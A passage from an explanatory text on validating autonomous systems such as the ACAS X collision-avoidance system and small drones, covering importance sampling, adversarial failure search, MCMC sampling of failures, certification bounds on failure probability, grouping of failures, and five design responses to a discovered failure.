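Plain simulation would need about 2.5 trillion runs to produce one failure on average, and over ten trillion to match the relative precision of this estimate. Lipkis and Agogino found the precision disappointing because an interval of three standard errors on either side of the estimate includes zero. That doesn't support their inference of a nearly 50% chance that the true probability was arbitrarily low. The estimate is 2.4 standard errors above zero, and the exact value is well within one standard error of it.

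The weights are a more serious problem. Including the original distribution limits the weight for each step to 20, but the weights multiply across steps, so the limit over ten steps is 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³. If the tester instead decided once per run whether to use the shifted distribution, the limit for the whole run would be 20. Lipkis and Agogino report that accuracy tends to fall as runs get longer.

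They also found that a partly trained adversary consistently led to estimates that were too low. Even a perfectly trained adversary learns only the most likely failure from each starting state. It covers failures on both sides of the runway because some runs start slightly to the left and others slightly to the right. If a kind of failure isn't the most likely one from any starting state, the adversary doesn't learn it, and the weighted runs may miss it too.

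When a search returns several separate failures, the tester can centre part of the proposal distribution on each. Each run should then follow one failure from start to finish, because if the simulator switched at random mid-run between a failure to the left and one to the right, the pushes would cancel out and the aircraft would land safely.

In a talk on the same work, Lipkis and Agogino reported that an adversary caused failures in 97% of its runs against ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. A failure meant that two drones came within 50 feet horizontally and 15 feet vertically of each other. The 97% measures how reliably the adversary caused failures, and without weights it does not estimate how often they would happen in normal flight.

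### Sampling the distribution over failures

Testers can also draw runs from the distribution over failures without knowing P(F). Lipkis and Agogino did this in 2025 with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that moves step by step through a distribution and needs to know only the relative probabilities of its points. Their version works as follows:

1. Start with the most likely failure that the adversary found.
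2. Make a random change to its disturbances and simulate the new run.
3. If the new run is safe, reject it and record the current failure again.
4. If the new run fails and is at least as likely as the current one, move to it. If it is less likely, move to it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two likelihoods.
5. Record the run and repeat from step 2.

In the separation example, 2-2-1-0 is half as likely as 2-1-0, so the method would accept a move from 2-1-0 to 2-2-1-0 half the time. Over many repetitions, it would record the three failures in the proportions 61%, 30% and 9%.

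MCMC needs a failure to start from, and if that failure is unlikely, it can take a very long time to reach the important part of the distribution. Starting from the most likely failure solves both problems, but MCMC may still stay among similar failures. To get from a failure on the left of a runway to one on the right by small changes, it would have to pass through safe runs, which it always rejects. The tester therefore needs a starting point in each separate group of failures.

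The recorded runs show what failures look like, but they don't show how common they are, because all of them are failures. To estimate P(F), Lipkis and Agogino begin with ordinary runs and gradually penalize those that stay far from failure until only failures remain. In a simpler notation than theirs, a run with distance d from failure has the weight P(τ) × e^(−wd). The penalty w rises from zero, where all runs keep their normal probabilities, towards infinity, where every safe run has a weight of zero. The failure probability then follows from

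log P(F) = −(the area under the curve of average distance against w)

In the separation example, where d is the closest level reached, the average distance is 1.62 at w = 0 and falls towards zero as w increases. The area under the curve is 4.104, and e^(−4.104) is 0.0165, the exact answer.

For the drone that drifts downwards, this method used about ten million runs and estimated log P(F) as −25.48, with a standard error of 0.575. The exact value is −25.34, so the estimated probability is about 13% too low. One standard error corresponds to a factor of 1.8 in the probability. Because the interval is computed on the logarithm, it cannot include negative probabilities.

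A second problem involved a real programming error. A hovering drone was supposed to correct its position whenever it moved away from the centre of a square, but a sign error in the code stopped it from doing so in narrow corridors along the diagonals. The drone left the square only if chance pushed it along one of these corridors for long enough. Plain simulation found no failures in as many runs as the complete method used. The adversary found the corridors after about 10,000 runs, and MCMC then generated many different failures in them. An engineer could recognize the diagonal pattern much more easily from these trajectories together than from one drifting drone.

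Both problems are very simple, so they don't show how well the method would estimate the risk of a complete collision avoidance system. Other researchers have trained models to approximate the failure distribution on harder problems. Delecki and colleagues tested their diffusion model on five problems with up to 1,200 random inputs per run, and its samples matched the true failure distribution better than samples from the methods they compared it with. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes a method that draws each disturbance from a proposal distribution that depends on the current state. On a pendulum problem, this method found several kinds of failure, while 200 plain simulations were all safe.

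*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) uses generated failures to help a car plan safer movements. It measures how many of the generated runs really fail, how closely they match the common failures, and how much of the variety among failures they cover. A search for τ* can do very well on the first two measures and still cover almost none of the variety. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) instead fits a statistical model of where failures occur, which the tester can use to look for failures, find the most likely one and estimate the overall probability of failure.

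### Certifying a maximum failure probability

A regulator may want a guarantee that the failure probability is below some limit, which is more demanding than an estimate with a standard error. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) derives such a guarantee for weighted runs, to check whether a system is safe when it starts from a set of conditions that engineers worked out from a simplified model.

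In one test, a car has to brake to avoid hitting the car in front. The supposedly safe starting conditions assume braking at 8 m/s², but the simulated car manages only 3 m/s². The method first learns roughly which starting conditions lead to a collision. It then draws a share α of its runs from that region and the rest from the original distribution of starting conditions, which in this test is uniform over the whole set. This limits every weight to W = 1/(1 − α), so no single run can dominate the estimate. With a confidence of 1 − β, the failure probability is at most

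average weight + √(2V log(2/β) / n) + 7W log(2/β) / (3(n − 1))

where safe runs count as zero in the average, V is the variance of the weights and n is the number of runs. In the braking test, the gap between this limit and the true probability shrank almost in proportion to 1/n. The gap for plain simulation shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

The last term of the formula makes the guarantee less useful for extremely rare failures. With α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, this term is about 17/n even if the other two terms are zero. Plain simulation with no failures gives an upper limit of about 3/n. The difference is large when the tester needs to certify a failure probability below one in a million.

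| Method | Runs needed, at best |
| --- | --- |
| Plain simulation, exact binomial limit | 3 million |
| Weighted runs, formula from Dietrich and colleagues | 17 million |
| Plain simulation, Hoeffding's inequality | 1.8 trillion |

The last row uses a formula that Corso and colleagues give for tests without failures. It is valid, but it ignores the very small variance of rare failures, so it requires far more runs than necessary. The formula for weighted runs gives a tighter limit than plain simulation only when failures are common enough for plain simulation to find about a hundred of them. Importance sampling may still estimate a very small probability much more accurately, but without an equally strong guarantee.

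All these limits apply to the failure probability in the simulator. More runs reduce the sampling error but don't correct a wrong wind model. A tester who has saved the weighted runs can check other assumptions about the disturbances without new simulations, because the same disturbances still produce the same runs and only the weights change. In the separation example, if the true probability of moving from level 1 to a failure is 0.1 rather than 0.05, all three weights double and the estimate rises to 0.033. Changing the policy does require new runs, because the system may then respond differently to the same disturbances.

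### Replaying and grouping failures

An engineer can replay the most likely failure to see where the system went wrong, whatever it implies about the total risk. The engineer can also change one disturbance at a time to find out which ones are necessary for the failure. If a collision still happens with the wind set to its average value, the wind disturbance wasn't necessary. Removing unnecessary disturbances usually also makes the trajectory more likely, so it can improve the result of an incomplete search.

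One replay can't show how many different problems a system has, and the ten best runs from the same search may not help. Lipkis and Agogino note that with enough training, the best runs will all be minor variations of the most likely failure. To find other failures, the tester can search from other starting states, or stop counting a known kind of failure and search again. In system B, which has 200 failing paths, each new search would then reveal another path.

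When there are too many failures to watch, software can group them. Lee and colleagues mention a method that sorts failure trajectories by common patterns. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, instead generated descriptions of failures in temporal logic, such as a pedestrian slowing down during the first two seconds and speeding up later. The algorithm varies and combines these descriptions and keeps those whose disturbances tend to cause failures.

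A description covers many trajectories, so its probability is more informative than that of a single run. In a representative sample of failures, the share of runs that fit a description shows how much that group contributes to the risk. For example, if the overall collision probability is 0.0003 and 70% of the sampled collisions involve a late change of advisory, those collisions have a combined probability of 0.00021, and the engineers know which problem to work on first. A group that contains τ* may contribute much less to the risk than a group of many slightly less likely runs.

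### Five responses to a failure

If a failure does merit concern, *Policy Validation* lists five possible responses. Each has a cost.

The designers can change the available actions, for instance by adding stronger climbs and descents, so that the policy can resolve some encounters it can't resolve now. Stronger manoeuvres are harder on passengers and can do more damage when the software chooses the wrong direction. Adding actions also makes the policy harder to compute. The state in the aircraft problem includes the previous advisory, so going from three advisories to five multiplies the number of state-action pairs by 2.8.

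Changing the reward can make the policy use its existing actions more safely. With a smaller penalty for changing an advisory, the policy will correct a bad one more readily, but pilots will receive more changes. The textbook shows this trade-off by giving a collision a penalty of θ and a change of advisory a penalty of 1 − θ. As θ approaches 1, collisions become rarer and changes more frequent. Pilots who receive too many changes may start to trust the system less, an effect that the model leaves out.

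The third option is to change the transition function. In the textbook's example, a higher acceleration limit lets the aircraft reach the advised vertical rate sooner. This reduces the real risk only if the aircraft or its pilots can respond faster, which may require new equipment or training. If the designers change only the number in the model, the policy will rely on manoeuvres that the aircraft can't perform, and the system may become more dangerous even though its test results improve.

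A better solver may help if the policy is poor because of approximations in its calculation. The designers can use a finer grid of altitudes and vertical rates, which takes more computing time and memory. Halving the spacing in both dimensions makes the table four times as large. A finer grid won't help with a collision that even the best policy under the model can't avoid.

Any of these changes gives the system a new policy and probably a new most likely failure. The tester has to search again, since a repair may remove one failure and create others. Checking that the new τ* is less likely than the old one is not enough, because a change from system A to system B would pass that test.

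The last option is not to deploy the system. This avoids its failures but gives up its benefits, and whatever is used instead may be worse. In the FAA's simulations, ACAS X still had near mid-air collisions, but fewer than TCAS, the existing system.
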